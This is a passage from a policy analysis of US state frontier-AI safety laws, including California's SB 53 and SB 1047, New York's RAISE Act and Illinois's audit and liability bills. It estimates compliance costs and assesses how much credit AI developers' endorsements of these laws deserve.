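To enforce a framework under SB 53, an attorney general has to show that the company departed from it. A company that writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause complies whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under the act. The act could encourage vagueness, since only precise commitments expose a company to fines. In this respect, SB 53 places a heavier burden on Anthropic, which had the most detailed commitments in the study,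 than on a company that had promised little.

Developers can also remove a commitment altogether. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came into force without the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

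SB 53 did not prevent this, because developers may rewrite their own frameworks. If Anthropic had left the pledge in its framework and then broken it, the attorney general could have sought a fine. After the revision, the same conduct could comply with the framework. Anthropic made the change publicly, as the act is meant to ensure, but the company was already publishing its policy before the law required it to.

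The revision also undercuts part of Anthropic's case for the bill. Its letter warned that without SB 53, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Five months after the bill became law, Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on how close its competitors were. The company can reasonably argue that a pause by one developer achieves less if its rivals carry on. But that is also a reason to pass a legal pause requirement that binds every developer, which SB 53 does not contain.

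A scorer should assess the endorsement as of September 2025, when the pledge was still in the policy and departing from it would have become punishable once the act took effect. The scorer should also note that SB 53 has been less of a burden on Anthropic since February 2026, because of a change Anthropic made itself.

### Estimates of compliance cost

Very few published figures show what these laws cost developers. The only one available for the RAISE Act comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an opinion piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart used the same chatbot method he had applied to the federal reporting rule. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. He described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee.

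At the consultants' rate of $148 an hour, this comes to between $158,000 and $416,000 in the first year, and between $41,000 and $237,000 each year after that. Even the top figure is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The estimate is unreliable for several reasons. Rinehart used a June 2025 draft that still required regular third-party audits and banned the release of "unreasonably" risky models, so the estimate should overstate the cost of the final act. The chatbots again had no company data, and this time there is no official estimate to check theirs against. Rinehart called such estimates "heroic" in his earlier work on other AI rules. They also don't appear to account for each company's baseline.

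Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to choose a method that understated its cost. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said that it would require few changes from most AI companies. The American Innovators Network, an industry campaign group, argued in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that it would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". A burden of one employee is much closer to Bores's description than to the campaign's, and the final act's heavier duties do not apply to small startups.

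There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. An earlier bill analysis from the California Legislature covers costs to the state, such as the Labor Commissioner's extra work on whistleblower cases. The trade groups that opposed the bill complained about its burden but gave no figure. The nearest industry figure is for the proposed federal rule on quarterly reporting, which Rinehart also discussed. The chief executive of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, estimated that the rule would cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year.

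All these figures fall in the lowest cost band, under $1 million a year. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries and an internal reporting channel but no audits, and there is no obvious reason it would cost ten times as much as the RAISE draft. The main exception would be a company whose late documentation delays a launch.

### What each developer said about SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. In its letter, Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This is unusually direct evidence on added cost, and it comes from the company that would get the most credit if its support seemed costly. But the letter was also meant to reassure legislators, who are more likely to pass a bill that sounds easy to comply with. It praised the bill for avoiding "the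 prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", a reference to SB 1047.

Anthropic endorsed the cheaper, narrowed version of the bill, since its letter refers to confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, a feature of that version. The bill could still have failed, so Anthropic had some chance of affecting the outcome. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer shortly beforehand that he was roughly 75% confident the governor would sign the bill by the end of the month. Anthropic was the only one of the five companies on the committee's list of supporters and opponents.

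OpenAI's main statement was a letter to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed "a parallel regulatory framework", such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI presented this as harmonisation that would spare companies from following overlapping sets of rules. Transformer read it as a way for companies to ignore California's rules by following looser ones elsewhere.

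There is a reasonable case for harmonisation, and SB 53 adopts a limited form of it for incident reporting, where the federal rule must be equivalent to California's. OpenAI's proposal did not require equivalence and would have excused companies from the whole act. OpenAI had signed the EU code, so SB 53 would have required almost nothing new of it. A scorer should record the letter as a request for an exemption. The bill still included independent audits when Lehane wrote, so his letter does not show what OpenAI thought of the final text.

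Meta's favourable comment, which also noted "areas for improvement", came too late to affect the legislature's vote but before the governor had signed the bill. Google and xAI are not on the committee's list, so their positions count as unknown.

The trade groups were more openly critical. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered "oppose unless amended" and sent a joint letter. They objected to quarterly reporting, to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized.

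They also argued that a revenue threshold would miss small developers of dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. This criticism is fair, and the governor's expert working group had also raised it. But extending the bill's duties to smaller companies would have created more opponents, so the argument is weak evidence that the groups wanted a stronger law.

### The EU Code of Practice

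The EU AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in the European Union. According to CSIS, providers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must produce technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, in addition to the three above SB 53's threshold, so the European law covers several times as many models as SB 53.

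The act states these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice spells out how a company can meet them. In some respects the code goes further than SB 53. It requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Its incident-reporting deadlines run from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, property or the environment. The code does not require companies to publish their frameworks in full, so publication was one of SB 53's main additions for companies that had signed the code.

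OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories should not get more credit than supporters of SB 53 just because the code is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to a company whether it signs or not. The added cost of signing is therefore the cost of following the code minus the cost of complying some other way, and it could be negative if the code makes it easier to satisfy the regulator.

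Signing the code also can't affect whether the AI Act exists. Anthropic's support for SB 53 made it slightly more likely that Anthropic and its competitors would face new legal duties, while its signature on the code only settled how it would meet duties it already had. Signing is still some evidence of a developer's attitude toward safety rules, since Meta and xAI could have signed the full code and chose not to. But Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the AI Act, and it may reflect an objection to particular terms instead of general opposition to safety rules.

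### Too weak, or a useful first step

Critics who think these laws are too weak have a strong case on enforcement. Transformer concluded that, without an auditor, catching a company breaking its safety commitments "would depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". Stelling and colleagues found that current frameworks are better at helping a company plan than at helping outsiders hold it to account, and SB 53 makes those frameworks its central requirement. The legislature also acknowledged in the act that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but the act does not require them to take it.

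Supporters mostly accept that the laws are modest. Ball doubted that mandatory disclosures would address most Americans' worries about AI, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". A published framework gives journalists, employees and competitors something specific to compare with a company's conduct. Courts may also use published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care, so a transparency law could make later lawsuits easier to win.

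The strongest argument for a first step is that other laws can build on it. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The record since then is mixed. Illinois adopted similar duties and added a mandatory audit, and a pending Michigan bill would also require an audit. New York instead amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely. A pending Massachusetts bill would leave outside evaluation optional, as SB 53 does.

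## Laws that require independent audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act largely leave developers to check their own compliance, while Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires an outside auditor to do it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as otherwise nearly identical, so a company that endorsed the Illinois act was mainly accepting the audit requirement. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York also requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough, but Cooley and Latham & Watkins both conclude that New York requires no such audit.

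### How a mandatory audit works

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor. A strict competence requirement makes the audit more credible but probably raises the fee, since few firms are likely to have that experience.

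In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and forbids tying the fee to the result. It does not define "financial interest", and an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. If the state assigned the auditor and billed the developer, the law would be more binding because the developer could not shop around, and the audit would cost the developer about the same.

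Illinois gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act does not mention access to the models themselves, and a developer could argue that a compliance audit doesn't need it.

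Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulation would give an independent evaluator much broader access, including the developer's most capable models, its unredacted risk report, and reasonable answers to relevant questions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). This access costs more because the developer has to protect its models while outsiders test them, but it lets the evaluator find out whether the developer's own tests missed something.

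The most important choice is what the auditor checks. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company ran the test and then did what the framework says should follow. An auditor applying an outside standard would also judge whether the test was adequate and the remaining risk acceptable. A developer can pass the first kind of audit by keeping its promises, however modest, but to pass the second it may have to change how it builds or releases models, which could cost far more than the audit.

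The Illinois audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and truthful statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them. The auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for small failures. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This assessment depends less on how the company worded its framework.

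The auditor sends its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same terms as under SB 53. Under the enacted text, the emergency management agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy, although Cooley's guide describes the full report as going to the state. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish its own review, including its opinion of the developer's redactions. Published criticism doesn't add to a developer's compliance spending, but it can drive away customers or help a plaintiff in court.

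In Illinois, a bad audit finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor must explain any material deviation and recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them. The attorney general can seek a fine if the report shows that the developer broke its own framework or made a false statement. A law could instead require a passing audit before a developer releases a model, and some federal proposals combine audits with powers of that kind. This would add the delay term to the cost formula, and delay would probably cost more than the rest of the audit.

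### California's voluntary system

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both concern independent audits of AI, but neither requires a frontier developer to have one.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write rules by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" to carry out audits, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show that they are competent and state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants manage conflicts of interest and are free of the audited company's control, and must set out procedures for suspending or removing designated organisations. These organisations may charge market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result. The act states that developers need not hire one of them, or undergo an audit, to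 operate in the state.

The June 2026 draft of the bill gave the state a larger role. It would have created a commission to publish a minimum standard, based on existing state law, and an advanced one. The criteria for the advanced standard included whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose and the people it affected. The final version dropped the commission and both standards. The agency now sets criteria for the verifiers, who propose the tests.

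AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet independence standards, and the agency can remove those that break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. Amendments loosened the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

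Under early versions of SB 813, if a state-approved body had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The presumption was rebuttable, so a plaintiff could still have won but would have needed evidence to overcome it. The enacted law contains no such presumption and gives developers no safe harbour. It provides that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can show a court a good audit, and a plaintiff can presumably do the same with a bad one.

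The difference matters for scoring because a company that endorsed the early version of SB 813 might have been seeking a benefit, while that reading doesn't fit an endorsement of the final text. For example, Firm X, the invented company, faced an expected liability of $5 million a year under law C. If certification had halved its chance of losing in court, the presumption would have been worth $2.5 million a year to it.

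The two California laws do not bind frontier developers today and cost them almost nothing directly. Their importance depends on later laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill as setting minimum standards for audits under any state statute, so if California later requires frontier developers to have audits, it will already have rules for the auditors.

### What an audit might cost

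The cost of an audit to a developer includes the auditor's fee, staff time and any delay to its releases. The delay should be close to zero in Illinois, because the audit is annual and is not a condition of releasing a model. By contrast, delay made up most of the cost of Firm X's law B.

An audit's cost in fees and staff time depends on the hours it takes. Suppose the auditors and the developer's staff together spend 20,000 hours, the equivalent of ten people working for a year. At $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart quotes for cybersecurity consultants, the audit costs about $3 million. At $500 an hour, which scarce specialists might charge, it costs $10 million. Both the hours and the higher rate are guesses. At the lower rate, though, the total stays between $1 million and $10 million unless the guess about hours is too high or too low by a factor of about three.

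Developers must also pay the state's costs of running the Illinois act, split among the companies it covers. Illinois's budget for this is also unknown, but the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that a similar programme, California's auditor scheme as it stood in July 2025, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If Illinois spent as much and divided it equally among five developers, each would pay $1 million to $2 million a year. This is probably too high, because Illinois has no register of auditors to maintain.

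The nearest established comparison is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law under which outside auditors report on the internal financial controls of larger listed companies. The Illinois act uses similar terms, such as "internal controls" and "generally accepted auditing standards". But the price of a Sarbanes-Oxley audit is a poor guide to the price of a frontier audit. Financial auditors apply detailed standards that others wrote, and they belong to a large profession with its own regulator. Frontier audits have fewer rules to check, which should make them cheaper, but the first few should still be expensive because there is no settled method and there are probably few qualified firms.

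These figures show a weakness in the Illinois penalties. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If the audit costs between $3 million and $10 million, paying the fine is cheaper. A well-known company is unlikely to do this openly because it would damage its standing with customers and legislators, but in that case the pressure to comply would come from its reputation, with little added by the fine.

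A company that endorsed SB 315 in 2026 also accepted an audit expense that doesn't begin until 2028, and Congress could override the state law before then. The act itself lets federal duties replace state ones only if the federal rule includes audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. If there is an even chance that a federal law without audits will override the act before 2028, the expected cost of the first audit falls by half.

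### Who supported the audit laws

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong, opposed it. PYMNTS reports that the audit clause drew pushback during the debate. As with any trade body, the association's opposition is only weak evidence of its members' own positions.

Anthropic's endorsement fits a position that it had been strengthening for two years. In 2024 it argued that some form of third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement, but that industry, government and academics should first learn by trial what worked. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted qualified third parties to test models above a computing threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Illinois audit requires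 less, so the endorsement shows that Anthropic would accept a modest version of what it was already requesting. The full request would cost more if it became law.

OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, and in the same spring supported another Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI had endorsed four more bills, all in California. He wrote that OpenAI "did not endorse" some of them in the past, and attributed the change to the recent jump in what AI models can do. He does not say which ones, or whether OpenAI had worked against them, so a scorer can't treat the post as an admission of earlier opposition.

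| Bill | Who has to act | Direct cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The state, and verifiers that seek designation | None, unless it hires one |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Possibly higher audit fees from 2029 |
| SB 1119 | Companies whose companion chatbots children and teenagers use | Age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls, less what it already does |
| AB 1864 | Gene-synthesis companies and makers of benchtop synthesis equipment | None |

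Only SB 1119 appears to put substantial duties on OpenAI. Lehane presents the bill as building on protections that ChatGPT already has for teenagers, so OpenAI already bears part of the cost, though the audits may be an added cost. OpenAI (2026) listed the audits among the provisions it supported in a letter to Governor Newsom on 28 August. AB 1864 may well be valuable, but its burden falls on other industries.

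OpenAI also earns less credit because of when it announced its support. The state Senate gave SB 813 its final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and the governor signed the bill on the day of OpenAI's announcement. The announcement can have had very little influence on whether SB 813 or AB 1405 became law. Support from a large developer would have been more useful to AB 1405's sponsors in 2025, when industry associations opposed the bill.

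Lehane's post also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". But OpenAI's best-documented statement before the law passed was its August 2025 letter asking for an exemption. A scorer should rely on the letter for what OpenAI did in 2025 and use the post as evidence of its position in 2026.

OpenAI would still prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, because federal officials could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. This argument is reasonable, and one federal audit would also be cheaper for OpenAI than several state ones. OpenAI's support for state bills is better evidence that it is willing to accept audits. It supported the Illinois bill before the governor signed it, and Lehane writes that it supports independent audits in the frontier legislation that Massachusetts is still considering. If OpenAI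 presses for a mandatory audit in Massachusetts, it will be asking for a duty that legislators might otherwise leave out.

### Whether an audit adds much to a transparency law

Critics can fairly call the Illinois act a transparency law with an audit requirement. The developer still writes the standard, so the auditor can only check whether it kept its own promises, and a vague promise leaves almost nothing to test. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as it can under SB 53. A company that failed its 2028 audit could delete the promise it had broken and pass in 2029. It could still be fined for the original breach, but only up to the cap.

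Supporters reply that outside verification is a real burden even when the standard is weak. Latham & Watkins call the audit "a significant new obligation". If a company quietly skipped a test that its framework requires, the attorney general would probably learn of it under SB 53 only if an employee spoke up. Under the Illinois act, an auditor can ask for the test records every year and must report a material failure to produce them. The company also has to keep records that an outsider can follow, which even careful companies may not do now.

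The critics are right about binding force, because on the six questions the audit changes who checks compliance but not who writes the standard or whether the developer can rewrite it. But the audit probably moves SB 315 from the lowest cost band to the next one up, so its supporters are right about cost. Endorsing SB 315 therefore deserves more credit than endorsing SB 53, but much less than supporting an audit against an outside standard that the developer must pass before release.

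SB 53 already gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and the audit could add to it, since a broken promise might now appear in a public list of deviations. The published reports may discourage vagueness, because each must describe the audit's methods and what the auditor reviewed, and a thin report would be embarrassing. A scorer can check whether a company has weakened its framework by comparing the version in force on the day it endorsed SB 315 with the version in force in January 2028. A company that had removed its most testable promises would have made the law it endorsed less demanding for itself.

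## Liability and the duty of care

A developer can't meet a duty of care with paperwork, as it can with reporting and audit duties. In most years the duty costs little beyond lawyers and precautions, but what the company might owe in a very bad year usually has no cap.

### Estimating expected liability

A scorer can break a developer's expected liability into four parts, all measured over a year:

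Expected liability = (chance of harm × damages × share borne by the developer) − insurance

The share combines the chance that the developer loses in court with the portion of the damages it must then pay, since a court may also blame the person who misused the model. The insurance term is the payout the developer can expect from an insurer, minus the premiums the developer pays. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so insurance rarely lowers the average cost of liability and mainly replaces a rare, ruinous loss with regular premiums.

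In the earlier example, Law C gave the invented Firm X a 0.1% chance each year of paying $5 billion. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that does $10 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that a court then holds Firm X liable for half the damages and another party liable for the rest. Firm X's expected share of the damages is 25%, so its expected liability is 0.2% × $10 billion × 25%, or $5 million a year.

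That figure assumes Firm X can pay. If it has only $3 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected liability falls to $3 million and the victims bear the rest. This weakens the deterrent. Suppose an extra safety test costing $2 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. The test would be worth doing because it would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. A firm that could pay in full would buy the test because it would save $2.5 million in expected liability, but Firm X would save only $1.5 million and would not. Liability also gives Firm X no extra reason to guard against the worst outcomes, because a $500 billion disaster would bankrupt it just as a $10 billion one would.

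The same law can deter developers to different degrees. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay a $5 billion judgment out of a few weeks' profit. A company that relies on investors' money would find it much harder to pay, because its investors might leave after a disaster.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but insurers prefer risks with a long claims history and a limited maximum loss, and AI catastrophes have neither. According to PPC Land (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks lawmakers should require AI companies to carry insurance anyway, because insurers would then have to work out the realistic risks. Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies fund a shared pool that pays out once a plant's own insurance runs out, and the industry's insurance paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in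 1979. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, warns against copying only the financial half of that system. Regulators know fairly well how to prevent nuclear accidents but don't yet know how to prevent AI accidents.

### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 is probably the most demanding frontier AI bill that any US state legislature has passed, although it never took effect. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure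 or from a model acting with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable gravity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework) and be able to carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping training and switching off every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

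From 2026, SB 1047 would have required an outside auditor to check compliance every year. The Illinois audit described earlier covers whether a company kept to its framework, but SB 1047's auditors would also have had to consider whether the company had taken reasonable care. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

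The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's cap is $1 million regardless of the model's cost. But the percentage-based penalty applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without causing such harm or threat risked a court order but not a fine.

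The attorney general could also recover damages, including punitive damages, with no cap. SB 1047 gave injured people no new right to sue, but it left in place other laws under which many of them already could. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the state's civil code makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Existing law, the baseline, therefore already included much of the bill's duty of care.

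The bill still added substantially to ordinary law. The state could sue without waiting for victims to do so. Courts would weigh the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company that weakened its protocol would therefore have weakened its own defence under SB 1047, whereas the easiest way around a promise under SB 53 is to delete it. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers. If a company had purposely and unreasonably arranged its affiliates to avoid liability, a court could make them all pay, so a developer could not safely put a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. That clause would not help if the whole group had too little money to pay.

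### What the August 2024 amendments removed

SB 1047 was stricter in July 2024 than when it passed. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee under the heading "support if amended". The company objected to a requirement that tests give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and to the state's power to seek large penalties when no harm had occurred. It argued that safety testing was too new for the state to prescribe, and that the bill should focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

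The legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted and refused others.

| Anthropic's request in July | Bill as passed in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Replaced by a nine-member board in an existing agency, which would make rules for audits |
| Before any harm, act only on missing, ignored or false protocols and on imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only for harm or imminent threats, but court orders possible for any violation |
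| Make a protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove mentions of criminal penalties and perjury | Civil penalty for lying to the government |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered |

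Fortune (2024) reported the change from criminal to civil penalties, and comparing Anthropic's letter with the final text shows most of the other changes. Senator Wiener confirmed Anthropic's influence, saying he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" that he believed met the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. Anthropic was therefore the most visible source of the changes but not the only one. The amendments also benefited researchers who modify open models, because someone who spent less than $10 million adapting a covered model would not count as its developer, as TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported.

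SB 53 includes two of Anthropic's requests that the legislature refused in 2024, a longer reporting deadline and the exclusion of contractors, so Anthropic was partly endorsing its own earlier requests when it endorsed the law.

Some of Anthropic's proposals would have reduced its burden, but one would have added to it. Anthropic wanted a developer to share liability for a catastrophe that someone else set off, if the developer's protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the harm. It argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, but an AI company can train a model not to help. In terms of Firm X's choices, Anthropic was resisting annual costs and accepting one that might never arise but could be enormous. It described the proposal as "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law", so some of this liability probably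 existed already.

### The developers' positions on SB 1047

Anthropic had promised to support the bill if all the amendments it proposed were adopted. Many were not, but on 21 August 2024 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He called the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He still worried that auditors would have to judge reasonable care with little guidance and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

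Amodei's letter to the governor is useful evidence on cost, whether or not Anthropic was right to stay neutral. He wrote that SB 1047 "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Saying so helped the bill, so he had some reason to understate the cost, but a company that expected the audits and shutdown rules to be crippling would have had little reason to write that.

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that risks such as biological weapons are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not "criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This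 is nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to California's attorney general and a state board enforcing the safety protocols, it said nothing about reasonable care, audits, penalties or liability. Its argument would have applied to almost any state law on catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's letter also endorsed three federal bills, which would have given the new US AI Safety Institute backing from Congress, widened access to research computing, and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of these bills put a duty on the company, so supporting them would earn it almost no credit in a cost-weighted score, though they might still be good bills.

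Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a legislative analysis that lists the registered positions of Google ("oppose unless amended") and Meta ("concerns"). Both positions predate the August amendments. According to a Future of Life Institute table of companies' lobbying, Google thought the safety rules would burden developers and wanted regulation aligned with federal efforts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman, a senior Meta executive, accused Wiener in June of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

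Meta had more to lose than its competitors because it released its models' weights for anyone to download. Once a model is public, its developer can't monitor it or take it back. The final bill did not require Meta to shut down other people's copies, but it required developers to test for the risks of modification, such as someone removing a model's safeguards. Reasonable care could have meant keeping some models private. Critics feared this and thought start-ups that depend on free models would suffer, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta's opposition therefore reflects the bill's higher cost to Meta and isn't good evidence that it cared less about safety than a company that sells access to closed models.

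Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. He posted on 26 August that it was a tough call but that "California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". The Assembly passed the bill two days later by 48 votes to 16, so his support could have mattered. xAI had not published a safety framework, which the bill would have required, so the bill would have added more to xAI's existing practices than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. However, xAI does not seem to have sent a letter itself.

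The trade groups were harsher than most of the companies. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill for "imposing untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". That does not match the final text, which set a standard of reasonable care, so a company that was careful is not liable even if its model causes a disaster. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill as "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that developers would not need an agency's permission to train a model.

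Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings.

### Illinois SB 3444: an endorsement with a negative cost

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444, which would reduce developers' existing liability, on 4 February 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

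The shield would have covered negligence, the ordinary basis for suing a company over an accident. It would have protected a careless developer whose model killed 100 people, but not one whose model killed 99. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a company did something intentionally with AI (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but still much harder than negligence.

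The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol only had to summarize subjects such as testing and cybersecurity at a high level, and the developer could redact it. The developer had to follow it "prior to the release of the frontier model", so a company that stopped monitoring a model after release might have kept its protection. A developer could also skip the documents if it did not foresee a material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The bill required no audit, and the only stated penalty for publishing nothing was the loss of the shield.

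A developer with a similar protocol would also have counted as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, the legal basis for the Code of Practice. The code's signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would probably have qualified with almost no new work.

Endorsing such a bill can have a negative cost, as in the case of Firm X. Suppose the firm already publishes suitable documents and faces $5 million a year in expected liability under ordinary law, nine-tenths of it from possible negligence. SB 3444 would add nothing to its spending and remove $4.5 million of its expected liability, for an added cost of −$4.5 million a year. In the very bad year, it would most likely save the firm $5 billion. A score that counted SB 3444 as one more safety law would give Firm X credit for endorsing a bill that saves it money.

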